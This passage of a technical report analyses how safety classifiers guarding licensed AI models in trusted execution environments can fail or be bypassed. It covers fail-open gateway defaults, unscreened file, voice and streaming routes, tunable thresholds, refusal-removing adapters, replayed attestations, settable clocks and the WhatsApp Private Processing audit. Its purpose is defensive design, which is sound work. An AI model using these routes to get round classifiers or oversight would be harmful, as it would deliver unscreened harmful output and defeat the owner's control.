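| TrueFoundry | Lets through, under the recommended setting | A stricter setting blocks on errors |
| Cisco | Lets through | Two separate settings control two kinds of failure |

Cisco has separate settings for when its gateway is unreachable and when the gateway returns an unusable reply. Its profile for a strict single-customer deployment blocks requests after an unusable reply but lets them through when the gateway is unreachable. Fiddler, which sells a guardrail service, also has two settings, but by default it blocks requests when the service is unreachable and lets them through when the detector inside it fails. The same installation can therefore fail closed in one case and open in the other. Reading the settings file is not enough to tell, because Cisco also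 keeps some older settings that default to "closed" but have no effect on how its checks behave. An auditor can find out by disabling the classifier in a test deployment, once for each kind of failure, and sending a prompt each time.

Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.11.0, AISIX let unscreened requests through unless its administrator had chosen otherwise, so the same settings file can have opposite effects before and after an upgrade. An earlier edition of TrueFoundry's documentation stated that guardrail errors do not block requests, but did not include the recommendation to tighten this later. If a licence names only a product and requires "guardrails on", the vendor's default in the installed version would determine whether unscreened requests get through.

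### Requests that never reach a classifier

A fail-closed setting only has an effect if the program attempts a check, and on some routes through a gateway it never does. AISIX screens chat messages and batch jobs but not its file routes, whatever guardrails the administrator has attached. It also does not screen reasoning, the text that some models write while working towards an answer. If a forbidden phrase appears only in the reasoning, the response goes through, and a deployment that shows reasoning to users would show them the phrase.

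The other products also have gaps. LiteLLM's Vigil Guard plug-in supports only the chat completions route. TrueFoundry does not screen speech or real-time requests, and it removes the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, before sending text to most of its guardrails. In LangWatch, real-time conversations do not pass through the gateway. Microsoft excludes audio models such as Whisper from its guardrails. On Microsoft's platform, an agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its underlying model, and the agent's tool calls are not scanned unless someone has configured a check for them.

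Records of failed checks do not reveal these gaps. *Guardrail Behavior* warns that an empty bypass field does not prove a request was fully screened, and a file transfer leaves no sign of a missing check. LangWatch marks real-time sessions as unscreened, but its ordinary successful responses have no header indicating whether a guardrail ran.

Most of these gaps are reasonable in a general-purpose gateway, where the customer chooses what to screen. If a licence requires every output to pass through the classifier, the operator would have to withhold voice, file handling and visible reasoning until the owner has a classifier that can screen them, and customers may not be willing to wait.

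### When the operator can cause the outage

In an ordinary cloud service, a classifier outage is an accident that the company running the service does not want and that outsiders cannot time. Such accidents can last for hours. On 29 May 2026 the Azure OpenAI service failed intermittently in several regions for almost seven and a half hours because of high memory use in a load-balancing component, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The reported fault was in load balancing rather than in the content filter, but a classifier on separate servers also depends on such components.

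If the classifier and the model are each available 99.9% of the time, each is down for an average of 86 seconds a day. Take a service with 10 million requests a day, spread evenly, whose components fail independently:

| Design | Accidental classifier failures | Operator disconnects the classifier for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open | About 10,000 requests unscreened | All 10 million unscreened |
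| Fail-closed, one classifier | About 10,000 requests refused | All 10 million refused |
| Fail-closed, two independent classifiers | About 10 requests refused | All 10 million refused |

A fail-closed service works only when both parts work, so its availability is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Downtime roughly doubles, from just under nine hours a year to about seventeen and a half. A fail-open service stays at 99.9%, but one request in a thousand goes unscreened. For a shopping assistant, many companies would accept those 10,000 unscreened requests to avoid the extra downtime. But these averages don't reflect the effect of a single long outage. A total classifier failure as long as the Azure incident would leave about 3.1 million requests unscreened under fail-open.

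This arithmetic does not apply to an operator who wants the classifier to fail. The operator controls the network and the computing capacity, so it can disconnect an outside classifier or leave it too little capacity to run, for a day or only for the minutes when a particular request arrives. The owner cannot use a 99.9% record to predict how often this will happen, because the record only measures how often parts break by themselves.

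A licence could require a minimum uptime for the classifier, but any realistic allowance for maintenance would include the few minutes someone needs to get a few harmful answers. The owner would also struggle to prove intent, because a deliberate disconnection and a faulty switch can leave identical records.

If the system is designed to fail closed, disconnecting the classifier stops the whole service. The operator gets no unscreened text this way, only an outage they could already have caused by turning off the machine.

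Stopping the model whenever the classifier fails makes it less available to honest customers, and for some of them the loss is serious. A hospital that uses the model to summarise records at night may need it most when a network failure has already caused trouble elsewhere. Its administrators might ask for an emergency switch that keeps the model running without the classifier, but anyone who can cause an emergency could then use the switch. A second classifier would be better. If the two fail independently, both are down for about one request in a million, though a shared power supply or a bad update could disable both at once. The owner could also include a smaller backup classifier that blocks more requests. This would annoy some users during an outage, but every request would still be screened.

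### Building refusal into the approved software

The most direct way to avoid losing the connection to the classifier is to run it in the same TEE as the model, so that no outside network separates them. This leaves less memory for the model. A classifier with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 16 gigabytes, or a fifth of the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

According to TrueFoundry's documentation, three of its built-in checks, including content moderation, are available only in the version that TrueFoundry hosts. For self-hosted installations, the documentation suggests alternatives that include moderation services from OpenAI and Amazon. A bank that followed this advice would run the model on its own premises and reach a remote classifier through its own network, so it would have to consider what happens when the classifier does not run.

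Even in a shared TEE, the classifier can run out of time, because the operator still decides how many processor cores the virtual machine gets and how many requests it receives. The measured program should therefore refuse by default and release text only after receiving an explicit "allow". Timeouts, crashes, empty replies and replies in the wrong format then all lead to a refusal, as do kinds of failure that nobody foresaw.

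LiteLLM's Cygnal plug-in implements half of this rule. It accepts a score only if it is a number from 0 to 1 and treats anything else as a failed check, but by default it lets the request through when a check fails. An owner would keep the strict score check and remove the fail-open option from the program. If the option remained as a setting outside the measurement, the operator could switch it on after the key arrives.

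A fail-closed rule also prevents the operator from skipping the check by falsifying the clock. The host supplies the time, so the operator may be able to make the program register that two seconds have passed when they have not. The program would then refuse a request unnecessarily, whereas under a fail-open rule it would let the request through unchecked.

At startup, the program can also load the classifier first, run it on prompts whose correct verdicts the owner has recorded, and request the weights' key only if the verdicts match. A damaged or missing classifier would then keep the model from starting. This adds some time to each restart and does not protect against later failures, so the check on each request is still necessary.

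If the classifier has to run elsewhere, the program needs evidence that a verdict belongs to the text it is about to release. Otherwise an "allow" issued for a harmless answer could accompany a harmful one. Let x be the prompt, r the response and n a random number that the program generates for this request. The classifier's side computes

d = Hash(n, x, r)

and signs d together with the verdict. Before releasing r, the program computes d again from its own copies of n, x and r and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the response by a single character, the hashes differ. The random number gives freshness, because a signed "allow" from an earlier request will contain the wrong n.

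This check has to be the last step before release. If another component translates or reformats the response afterwards, the classifier's verdict applies to a text that the user never receives. The classifier's signing key also needs protection, and if it is kept in a separate TEE, the two environments need a way to establish trust in each other.

### Streamed responses

Chat services usually stream responses, sending each piece as soon as the model produces it. This conflicts with screening because a classifier judges a passage better when it can read all of it. A program can hold back the whole response for checking, hold back one chunk at a time, or send the text immediately and check it afterwards. With the last option, some text reaches the user before the classifier has judged it, even when nothing has failed.

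AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for scanning a response in chunks. By default, Amazon's guardrails hold each chunk until the scan is complete. In asynchronous mode, the service sends chunks immediately while the scan runs in the background, and blocks later chunks once it finds a problem. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a similar choice in a guardrails library. The library waits for every check by default, but with streaming turned on, violating text "may briefly appear" before the guardrails stop it.

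On an ordinary website, text that appears briefly before a "block" may do little damage, since the page can remove it. But the operator of a licensed deployment controls the network that carries the response and can keep every piece that leaves the TEE, even if a "block" comes later.

Streaming is attractive because it is fast. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports an average of 0.55 seconds before the first piece of text with streaming, against 3.68 seconds without it. But NVIDIA measured the faster figure with a default option that, according to its blog post, streams text to the user while the guardrail is still collecting it for moderation. The default chunk is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words of English, so a short harmful answer could fit entirely inside it. The 0.55 seconds is therefore not a fair estimate for a system that holds each chunk until the guardrail has checked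 it.

If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token chunk takes four seconds to fill, and the user then waits for the classifier as well. With 40-token chunks, the first chunk is ready to check after 0.8 seconds. However, a 1,000-token response then needs 25 checks instead of 5, and each check covers less of the passage unless the program also supplies the preceding text. NVIDIA's default is to supply 50 tokens of earlier context. An owner would have to test whether its classifier still recognises a harmful answer split into such small pieces.

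When streaming, LangWatch allows 50 milliseconds to check each chunk and always lets the chunk through if the check takes longer, so that a slow classifier never stalls the stream. It doesn't check the whole response afterwards. Under a licence, the program should instead pause the stream and end it if no verdict comes. TrueFoundry and MuleSoft skip output checks on streamed responses. Users who can turn on streaming, which in TrueFoundry means setting one field in the request, can therefore avoid the output check.

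AISIX is stricter. Once it has held back part of a stream, it does not release the text if it finds nothing it can scan, even when the administrator has set other failures to fail open. It still passes on correctly formatted data of a type it does not recognise, which is another reason for an owner to restrict the measured program to a few known formats.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes proof-of-guardrail, a design that produces evidence of screening for individual responses. The paper considers a developer who runs an AI agent as an online service and claims to screen its responses. The user cannot see the machine, so they cannot tell whether the developer skipped or altered the guardrail. A model owner is in a similar position with an operator, although in the paper the user does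 the checking.

The design places a wrapper program in a TEE. The wrapper contains an open-source guardrail and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including its tool calls.

1. The TEE measures the wrapper, with the guardrail and its settings.
2. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper. The measurement does not cover the agent, so its design stays secret.
3. A user sends a prompt x, and the agent produces a response r under the guardrail's control.
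4. The TEE signs an attestation that contains the measurement and Hash(x, r).
5. The user compares the measurement with that of the public source code, recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

Jin and colleagues built this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated three kinds of tampering. In 10 trials they changed a line of the guardrail's code, and each time the measurement no longer matched. In 100 trials they changed a byte of the attestation, which broke the signature, and in another 100 they changed the response, which altered the hash. Verification caught all 210 changes. This result is expected from the cryptography, so the trials mainly test the implementation. None of them involved a guardrail that stopped responding, where the result would depend on the wrapper's error handling.

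Running inside the TEE made each step 25% to 38% slower. A check with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, took 547 milliseconds on average instead of 421, and producing a response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1. The delay came from encryption and network proxies, according to the paper. Each attestation took another 98 milliseconds to produce and about 5 to verify. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the agent, mostly because the enclave has to keep all its software in memory. These figures come from one small server that called outside services for its models, so they are weak evidence about a large model running on its own GPUs.

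Using outside services also limits what the proof covers. Llama Guard ran behind another company's API, and the measured code specified only which service to call and how to treat the answer. The paper suggests ways to confirm that the wrapper has reached the genuine service, but leaves the verifier to decide whether to trust that service. With this arrangement, the outage problem would remain if the operator controls the network. The experiments also ran without streaming, although according to the paper the design is compatible with guardrails that screen streams.

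One version of the system leaves the prompt out of the signed hash, so the proof shows that a response passed the guardrail but not which prompt it answered. Someone checking the proof could not tell a "yes" to a harmless question from a "yes" to a harmful one.

Even a complete proof does not show whether the classifier reached the right verdict. On ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.56 out of 1. Nearly half of the unsafe examples would therefore have passed with a valid proof attached. Another classifier or test set would give different figures, and an owner worried about serious misuse would presumably choose a classifier built for that purpose, but the proof would still not show whether its verdicts were right.

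The guardrail has to be open-source so that users can compute the expected measurement, but this also lets a malicious developer test responses against a private copy until a harmful one gets through. A model owner can avoid some of this by keeping the classifier's weights encrypted, because the owner already knows the correct measurement and does not need outsiders to verify it. The operator could still try prompts against the running classifier, but only through the licensed deployment, where usage limits and logs can apply.

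Jin and colleagues also warn that the agent, which the TEE does not measure, might get around the guardrail without changing the wrapper's measurement if it could run commands inside the enclave. Their remedy is to accept only prompts and similar text from the developer, not executable code. A licensed deployment that lets customers add tools or plug-ins would need the same restriction. They conclude that developers should not advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

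An owner may not need a separate proof for every response. If the key service has approved a program that cannot release unscreened text, the attestation at startup covers every response while that program runs unaltered. Signed proofs are more useful as records. Each takes 98 milliseconds, so an owner might require one for only one response in a hundred, or a single signed summary of many responses.

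### Test prompts as an outside check

An owner can also test the service from outside by sending prompts that the approved classifier is certain to block and checking whether the service answers them. This requires no access to the operator's machines or to customer data. It can also reveal a route that everyone overlooked in the audit, but only if the test prompts use it.

Given the error rates above, a harmful test prompt might pass a classifier that is working normally, so the owner should try each prompt on the exact approved version beforehand and keep only those it always blocks. The model must also be one that answers the prompt when the classifier is not running. If the model refuses on its own, the owner will see a refusal either way and learn nothing about the classifier. The owner can avoid this problem by training the classifier to block a harmless nonsense phrase and using that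 phrase as the test prompt.

Suppose that a fraction p of traffic bypasses screening, at random, and that the owner sends k test prompts. The probability that at least one of them gets an answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of traffic bypasses the classifier, 300 test prompts have about a 95% chance of detecting it. Smaller fractions require proportionally more prompts. A fail-open system whose classifier is available 99.9% of the time leaves 0.1% of traffic unscreened, and detecting that with the same probability takes about 3,000 prompts. Both numbers are tiny compared with 10 million requests a day, so expense is not a serious obstacle. Delay matters more, because an owner that sends ten test prompts a day needs a month to reach 300, and in that month a 1% bypass would let through about 3 million unscreened requests.

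The formula assumes that the operator treats test prompts like any others. An operator who can recognise them can run the classifier on them and skip it for other requests, and then no number of tests will detect the bypass. Encrypting prompts from the user to the TEE hides their wording, but the operator can still see when they arrive and which account or network address they come from. Tests should therefore come from ordinary-looking accounts at irregular times. Even then, they will miss a bypass reserved for a few chosen users unless the owner sends them from one of those users' accounts.

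The owner of the weights can test a public cloud service by signing up as a customer. To test a bank's internal system, the owner would have to ask the bank for an account, and the bank could then run the classifier only on the owner's prompts. The measured program could instead generate test prompts inside the TEE, mix them with real traffic and report the results when it renews its permission with the key service. The operator could not identify these prompts by sender. But they would test only the routes that the program's developers knew about, so they are less likely than an outside test to reveal a route the developers missed.

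## Settings that are not measured or that change after attestation

A program that releases text only after an explicit "allow" still depends on the settings that determine what its classifier allows. Many inference programs read these settings from files outside the image so that customers can adjust them without rebuilding it. If the measurement does not cover those files, an operator can weaken the safeguards without changing the program, its measurement or its attestation.

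### The gap between the check and the use

Suppose the hardware measures an approved image at 09:00. At 09:01 the program reads its settings from a host-supplied disk. One setting makes the classifier block any text with a harmfulness score of at least 0.5 out of 1. The key service accepts the attestation at 09:02 and releases the key. At 14:00 an administrator changes the threshold to 0.99. The program rereads its settings every few minutes, so it soon starts using the new value and lets most harmful responses through. An attestation made at 15:00 would contain the same measurements as the one accepted at 09:02, because the hardware measured the image only at launch.

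Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. The owner in this example has two problems. The settings file was not measured, so the operator could have supplied 0.99 from the start. The program also accepted a new value after it had the key, so a key service that had inspected the file at 09:02 would still have missed the change. The safeguard works only if the original file is checked and the program cannot load different settings later.

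### Launch measurements, run-time measurements and unmeasured inputs

| Kind of input | Typical contents | What an attestation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Measured at launch | Firmware, operating system, base image | A hash that stays the same until the next restart |
| Measured at run time | Packages, models and settings loaded later | A value that changes with every recorded item |
| Never measured | Host-supplied settings, network addresses, the time, prompts | Nothing |

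To produce a launch measurement, the processor hashes the virtual machine's initial memory before any of its software runs. The measurement doesn't cover anything the software loads afterwards, unless the measured code checks it.

Run-time measurements use a register that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. If R is the current value and x is a new item, the new value is

R′ = Hash(R, Hash(x))

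If a program loads a strict settings file, then a lenient one, then the strict one again, the register does not return to its earlier value. The lenient file leaves a trace that lasts until the next restart. The result also depends on the order of loading, so three files could produce six different values. The verifier therefore usually receives a log of the loaded items as well. It recomputes the register from the log to confirm that the log is complete, then judges each item. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the two main technologies for confidential virtual machines. TDX has four such registers. With SEV-SNP, a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM), a software version of the security chip found in many computers, can provide them.

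These registers are only as reliable as the software that fills them, because the hardware does not detect when a program reads a file. Hess and colleagues raised this point about a design Meta was considering, in which software inside the virtual machine would measure each application container. A malicious application that escaped its container and took control of the virtual machine could then produce attestations with false container measurements. The program should also load and record its settings before it receives the key, because otherwise the register changes too late to affect the key service's decision.

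Some inputs, such as user prompts and network addresses, have to remain unmeasured because they aren't known in advance. Trail of Bits advises developers to treat everything outside the measured boot process as potentially hostile.

### The settings that safeguards depend on

| Setting | How a change can weaken the safeguards |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The classifier scores text as before but blocks less of it |
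| Blocked categories | The classifier no longer screens for a whole subject, such as weapons |
| Classifier version | The program loads an older classifier with a known gap |
| System prompt | The model receives instructions to answer requests it would otherwise refuse |
| Routing | Some users' requests go to a path with weaker screening |
| Fine-tuned add-on | The model behaves differently although the licensed weights are unchanged |

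Add-ons are hard to deal with because customers have good reasons to want them. A law firm might train one on its own documents so that the model writes in the house style. A common type, the low-rank adapter, leaves a matrix of weights W as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains about 67 million numbers. At rank 16, the adapter's matrices B and A together contain about 262,000, or 0.4% as many, so an operator could store many adapters and swap them quickly. An adapter can improve the house style, but it can also remove the model's refusals or make the model write harmful answers in a code that the classifier does not recognise.

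Measuring an adapter identifies the file but does not show how it changes the model's behavior, so the owner has to test each adapter before approving it. The firm may object because an adapter can retain traces of confidential documents. One compromise would be to run the owner's tests in a TEE on the firm's premises and send back only the scores.

Settings that seem to affect only speed or capacity can also weaken a safeguard. Suppose the classifier reads at most 8,000 tokens of a prompt and the model's limit is also 8,000. If the operator raises the model's limit to 100,000, the classifier will leave up to 92,000 tokens unread. An owner should therefore check what every setting would do at its extreme values.

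### One program that can block or only label

In Azure OpenAI, for example, settings determine what Microsoft's content filters block. Classifiers rate prompts and responses for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, each as safe, low, medium or high. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the service blocks text rated medium or high by default, and any customer can change this threshold, separately for prompts and responses. Customers with Microsoft's approval can also turn the filters off or choose "annotate only", which returns the ratings but blocks nothing.

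Take a response that the classifier rates as medium for violence:

| Setting | Who can choose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block low and above | Any customer | Blocked |
| Block medium and above (default) | Any customer | Blocked |
| Block high only | Any customer | Delivered |
| Annotate only | Approved customers | Delivered with the label "medium" |
| No filters | Approved customers | Delivered |

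If a service like this ran in a TEE whose measurement covered only the program and its classifiers, all five settings would produce the same attestation. A company with its own moderation team may have good reason to prefer labels, but in a licensed deployment the model owner would not receive them.

Microsoft's published configuration template has separate fields for a filter's threshold, whether it is enabled and whether it blocks. The sample settings enable the filter for copied code but don't let it block anything. An auditor who confirmed only that each filter was enabled would miss that this one blocks nothing.

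Settings can also differ from one request to the next. Microsoft lets a caller name a filter configuration in the header of a text request, which overrides the deployment's configuration for that request. The named configuration must already exist, so the header presumably does not bypass the approval rule. But an inspector who looked only at the deployment's settings would not know which filter had applied to a particular request. When an administrator assigns a different configuration to the whole deployment, it takes effect immediately.

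Microsoft's documentation describes these settings inconsistently. In its guardrails overview, Microsoft calls the low threshold the "least restrictive" and the high one the "most restrictive", although the low threshold flags the most content. *Configure content filters* describes blocking content rated low or above as the strictest configuration. If a licence asked for the "most restrictive" setting, an operator could cite the overview and block only the most severe content. The licence should instead list the ratings that the program must block.

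Microsoft can enforce its approval rule because it runs the service. In a licensed deployment the operator runs the service, so the measured software has to enforce the rule.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

The best public evidence about unmeasured settings comes from Hess and colleagues' security review of WhatsApp's Private Processing service. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (April 2025) described the service as an optional way to process messages with AI without letting anyone, including Meta, read them.

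Six consultants from Trail of Bits carried out the main review from 3 to 28 February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had full access to the source code and to deployed machines, and considered attacks by Meta insiders with physical access. Such an insider has much the same powers as the operator of a licensed model, so the findings largely apply to operators too. Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical tampering or side-channel attacks, or review the chipmakers' firmware.

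They reported 28 findings and checked Meta's fixes in April and May, with one further check in August:

| Outcome | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Left open | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

Trail of Bits states that Meta made these fixes before launch and deliberately left the other eight issues open. The two partly resolved high-severity findings were the lack of reproducible builds and an attestation that did not prove the processor belonged to Meta. A second consultancy, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days examining the service in the first half of 2025, as described in its *Public Report Meta WhatsApp Message Summarization Service*.

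**Environment variables (TOB-WAPI-13, high).** At startup, WhatsApp's virtual machines copied configuration files from a disk image that the host supplied. One file set environment variables, the named values that programs read when they start. Some environment variables affect which code a program loads, but Meta's design handled the file as harmless data. Anyone who could alter the disk image could therefore have run their own code inside the virtual machine. The attestation would have remained valid because the disk image was not measured. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and limits each value to 50 characters, which can only be letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.

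**Hardware-description tables (TOB-WAPI-17, high).** The host also supplied ACPI tables, which describe a machine's devices to its operating system and can contain small programs. The design relied on the launch measurement to protect startup, but the initial memory that the processor hashes does not include these tables. A malicious host could have used them to reach protected memory, again without changing the attestation.

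AMD recommended recording the tables in a measured boot process, for example with a vTPM. Meta instead put the expected hash of the table inside the launch measurement and wrote a bootloader that compares the host's table with it. An altered table fails the comparison, and anyone who changes the expected hash also changes the launch measurement. Meta's approach is simpler for the verifier than a run-time register, but any change to the table requires a new launch measurement.

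**Model files that failed verification (TOB-WAPI-23, low).** WhatsApp's virtual machines compare model weights and system prompts with hashes in a public log. The main service was supposed to start only after this check succeeded, but the startup configuration set only the order of the two jobs and did not require the check to succeed. When Hess and colleagues altered a file as a test, the verification job reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. Users had no way to tell that the check had failed. Meta added the missing dependency, and a repeat test confirmed that the service no longer starts after a failed check.

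The cause was similar to the fail-open error handling that lets unscreened prompts through, except that it took effect once, at startup. The rating was low because the review was concerned with message privacy. A model owner should probably take the problem more seriously, because the files that the program failed to verify would include the classifier's weights and policy.

The earlier finding about rearranged files (TOB-WAPI-19) also applies to system prompts. In the reviewers' example, a prompt written for short conversations could replace the one for long conversations. The review's summary lists this finding as resolved, but its detailed results list it as unresolved.

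**Missing freshness (TOB-WAPI-7, high).** When a phone connected, the service presented an attestation tied to the TEE's public key but containing nothing chosen by the phone. The design treated any valid attestation as proof that the phone was connected to that TEE at that moment. An attacker who had once extracted a TEE's private key could have kept access by presenting the same attestation from ordinary hardware. Meta now includes a random value from the phone in each attestation, and the phone rejects any attestation without it. Trail of Bits recommends that new designs go further and tie the attestation to a value computed from the connection's whole opening exchange.

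A key service also needs to require a new random number for every request, so that an old attestation cannot be replayed. The service encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the attestation, so a replayed attestation is useless to an operator who lacks the matching private key. But anyone who has extracted that private key could replay the attestation, receive the weights' key and run the model without a classifier.

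### Encrypted disks that the host can alter

A virtual machine that must keep settings or usage totals through a restart usually stores them on an encrypted disk. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) reported a weakness in eight confidential-computing systems that did this. All eight used LUKS2, the standard Linux format for encrypted disks, which was designed to protect data on disks in ordinary computers and servers.

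A LUKS2 disk begins with a header that specifies the encryption method. The header has no protection against tampering, and the affected virtual machines accepted whatever method it specified, including no encryption. Someone with write access to the disk could make a virtual machine treat an unencrypted disk as encrypted. An operator has this access because it controls storage. The virtual machine would then read settings that the attacker had written and store its secrets where the attacker could read them. Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the weakness.

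Its consultants found the first case during a security review on 8 October 2025, and by 30 October seven of the eight projects had released fixes. The eighth, Confidential Containers, replied that nobody was using the relevant code in production. The maintainers of the Linux disk-encryption software made a partial change but kept the no-encryption option for compatibility with older disks. They warned that LUKS is not intended to detect tampering in this setting.

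All the remedies that Trail of Bits describes begin by copying the header into protected memory, so that the host cannot change it between the check and the use. The software can then do one of the following:

- Verify a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. This detects any change to the header. Trail of Bits prefers this method, and two projects adopted it.
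- Check that every security-relevant field has an approved value. This works with existing disks, and the other five projects chose it.
- Add the header to the measurements, leaving out the parts that are random for each disk, so that a key service can decide which configurations to accept.

The same precaution applies to other settings that the host supplies. The program should copy the file into protected memory, check the copy, and use only that copy.

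None of these remedies prevents the operator from restoring an older copy of the entire disk, which would still have a valid header and correct encryption. If the disk holds a usage count of 900,000 requests, last week's copy might hold 200,000. The program would still need an outside record of the count to detect the substitution.

### Deciding which settings to accept

A safety setting is most secure inside the measured image. This suits rules that seldom change, such as the list of categories to block. For settings that change often, the image can instead contain the model owner's public key, and the program can refuse any settings file the owner has not signed.

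The signature should cover more than the settings themselves. Let s be the settings, u their purpose, c the customer and v a version number. The owner signs

Hash(u, c, v, s)

A hospital may need a looser threshold for discussions of self-harm, and including c prevents another customer from using the hospital's file. Including u prevents a file made for speed tests from working in production. Hess and colleagues similarly advised Meta, in the case of WhatsApp, to tie each private file's hash to the purpose Meta had registered it for.

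As with a signed list of reference values, the version number helps only if the program can check it against the lowest version still acceptable. The key service can send that minimum with the key for the weights.

A customer can have some freedom without asking for a new signature each time. Suppose the program blocks text with a score at or above a threshold. The owner signs a threshold of t₁, the operator enters t₂, and the program uses

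t = min(t₁, t₂)

If the owner signs a blocking threshold of 0.5 and a school enters 0.3, the program uses 0.3 and blocks more. If an operator enters 0.99, the program still uses 0.5. For blocked categories, the program can combine the owner's and operator's lists, so the operator can add a category but not remove one of the owner's.

The operator still has to supply some details, such as network addresses and certificates. The program should accept only a fixed list of these and check each against a narrow format, as Meta now does with environment variables. Meta took the same approach to another finding, about the channels a virtual machine uses to exchange data with virtual devices. Its operating system now refuses any channel not on an explicit list.

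The program should refuse to start if its configuration file contains an unknown setting. If an engineer trying to make screening stricter types "treshold" instead of "threshold", a program that ignores unknown names will start with its default threshold, and nobody may notice. Refusing to start will annoy administrators, but they can correct a spelling mistake in minutes.

Trail of Bits says that negative tests, which give a system bad inputs, could have caught many of the problems at WhatsApp. For a licensed deployment, a tester could supply an unsigned settings file, an expired one and one made for another customer, and check that the program rejects all three.

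### Attesting each connection and repeating attestation

Attesting every connection with a new random number proves that a TEE holding the right private key is responding now. It does not show which settings that TEE is using, because even a fresh attestation may contain only the measurements taken at launch.

The program can fill this gap with the small data field that TEE hardware lets software include in an attestation. WhatsApp uses it for a hash of the TEE's public key. A licensed deployment could fill it with

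d = Hash(n, P, s)

where n is the key service's random number, P is the TEE's public key and s is the settings in use. The key service knows n and P, so it can compute d for each approved version of the settings and look for a match. The program could give a false value for s, but only if someone had altered it or the owner had approved a faulty program.

If the key service checks this value every hour, it will detect a lasting change within an hour. But a program that accepts unsigned changes could run with a lenient setting for ten minutes and then return to the approved one. A check at a random moment in that hour would have a one-in-six chance of catching it. With a run-time register, the key service would detect the change at the next check, because the register does not return to its earlier value.

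Repeated attestation takes little computing time. Jin and colleagues measured a tenth of a second per attestation, so 24 a day would take less than three seconds. The larger drawback is that the deployment needs a working connection to the key service.

### A 24-hour key lease

Suppose a key lease, the renewable permission to run the model, lasts L = 24 hours and the program renews it every r = 6 hours. At each renewal, the program sends a new attestation that covers its current settings, and the key service replies with a signed permission for another 24 hours.

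The program renews at midnight, 06:00 and 12:00 on Monday. At 15:00 the model owner discovers that the approved settings let through a category of harmful request and withdraws approval. When the model stops depends on the program and on what the operator does:

| Program and operator | When the model stops |
|---|---|
| Program erases the weights; operator lets messages through | Monday 18:00, at the next renewal |
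| Program erases the weights; operator blocks messages | Tuesday 12:00, when the last lease ends |
| Same program with a clock the operator can set; operator blocks messages | Whenever the operator chooses |
| Program has no code to erase the weights | At the next restart |

After a withdrawal, the weights remain usable for at most r if messages get through and at most L if the operator blocks them. If the key service breaks down by accident, an honest customer has at least L − r, or 18 hours, before the model stops. Renewing every hour would reduce r to one hour and increase L − r to 23 hours. Shortening the lease would reduce what an operator gains by blocking messages but leave less time to repair the key service.

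In the last row of the table, the lease has no effect because the decrypted weights stay in memory after it expires. The measured program must therefore contain code that stops accepting prompts, overwrites the weights in processor and GPU memory, deletes the data key and removes any decrypted copy from disk. An auditor should examine this code as carefully as the path through the classifier. For example, if the program waits for current requests to finish before erasing anything, one very long request could postpone the erasure indefinitely.

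The program also needs a clock that the operator cannot set. If the host's clock ran at half speed, a 24-hour lease would last 48 hours. Hess and colleagues recorded that, at the time of the audit, WhatsApp's virtual machines accepted files from the host that included their clock-synchronisation settings. For one certificate check, the reviewers recommended using the time supplied by the client instead.

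Enforcing a lease requires the elapsed time but not the date, so a protected timer in the processor, like the one in Meta's later design, may be enough. The timer has to keep counting while the virtual machine is paused. Otherwise, an operator could run the model for one hour a day and make a 24-hour lease last 24 days. The program should also count from the moment it sends the renewal request. If it counted from the reply, the operator could hold back a signed permission and deliver it days later. When the count starts at the request, a reply that takes five hours to arrive leaves 19 hours of a 24-hour lease.

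If the hardware has no protected timer, a lease could end after a fixed number of requests, which the program can count in protected memory. A restart would clear the count, but the program would then have to get the key from the key service again. With a limit of 10 million requests, a service that handles 10 million a day would need to renew its lease daily. An operator who wanted only a few hundred harmful answers could stay under that limit for years, so the owner would have to set a much lower limit or require hardware with a protected timer.

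## Debugging, diagnostic and maintenance access

Fixed settings and key leases make a deployment harder to tamper with but also harder to repair. When a service slows down or crashes, the operator's engineers want to see error messages, memory use and the state of the running program. They also have to install security patches and restore failed machines. The usual tools for these jobs read or change a running program. In a TEE that holds licensed weights, a tool that reads memory can copy the weights, and one that changes programs can switch off the classifier.

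Security patches cannot wait long. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli et al., 2025), NCC Group's review of WhatsApp's AI service, describes continuous scans of third-party software at Meta and a policy that requires a fix for any flaw with a severity score of 4 or more out of 10. Administrators often patch a server by replacing a software package while the machine runs. An operator who could do this inside the TEE could also replace the classifier, so a patch has to arrive as a new approved image, followed by a restart.

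Meta's virtual machines also disallow migration, which can move a running virtual machine to another server so that engineers can repair the first one. Migration copies the machine's memory, which would include the weights of a licensed model. Without migration, a repair interrupts service on that server while the weights reload.

### Debug modes and how the attestation reports them

Chipmakers and cloud companies offer debug modes so that developers can find faults in software written for a TEE.

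| Technology | What its debug mode gives up | Where the evidence appears | What the key service must reject |
|---|---|---|---|
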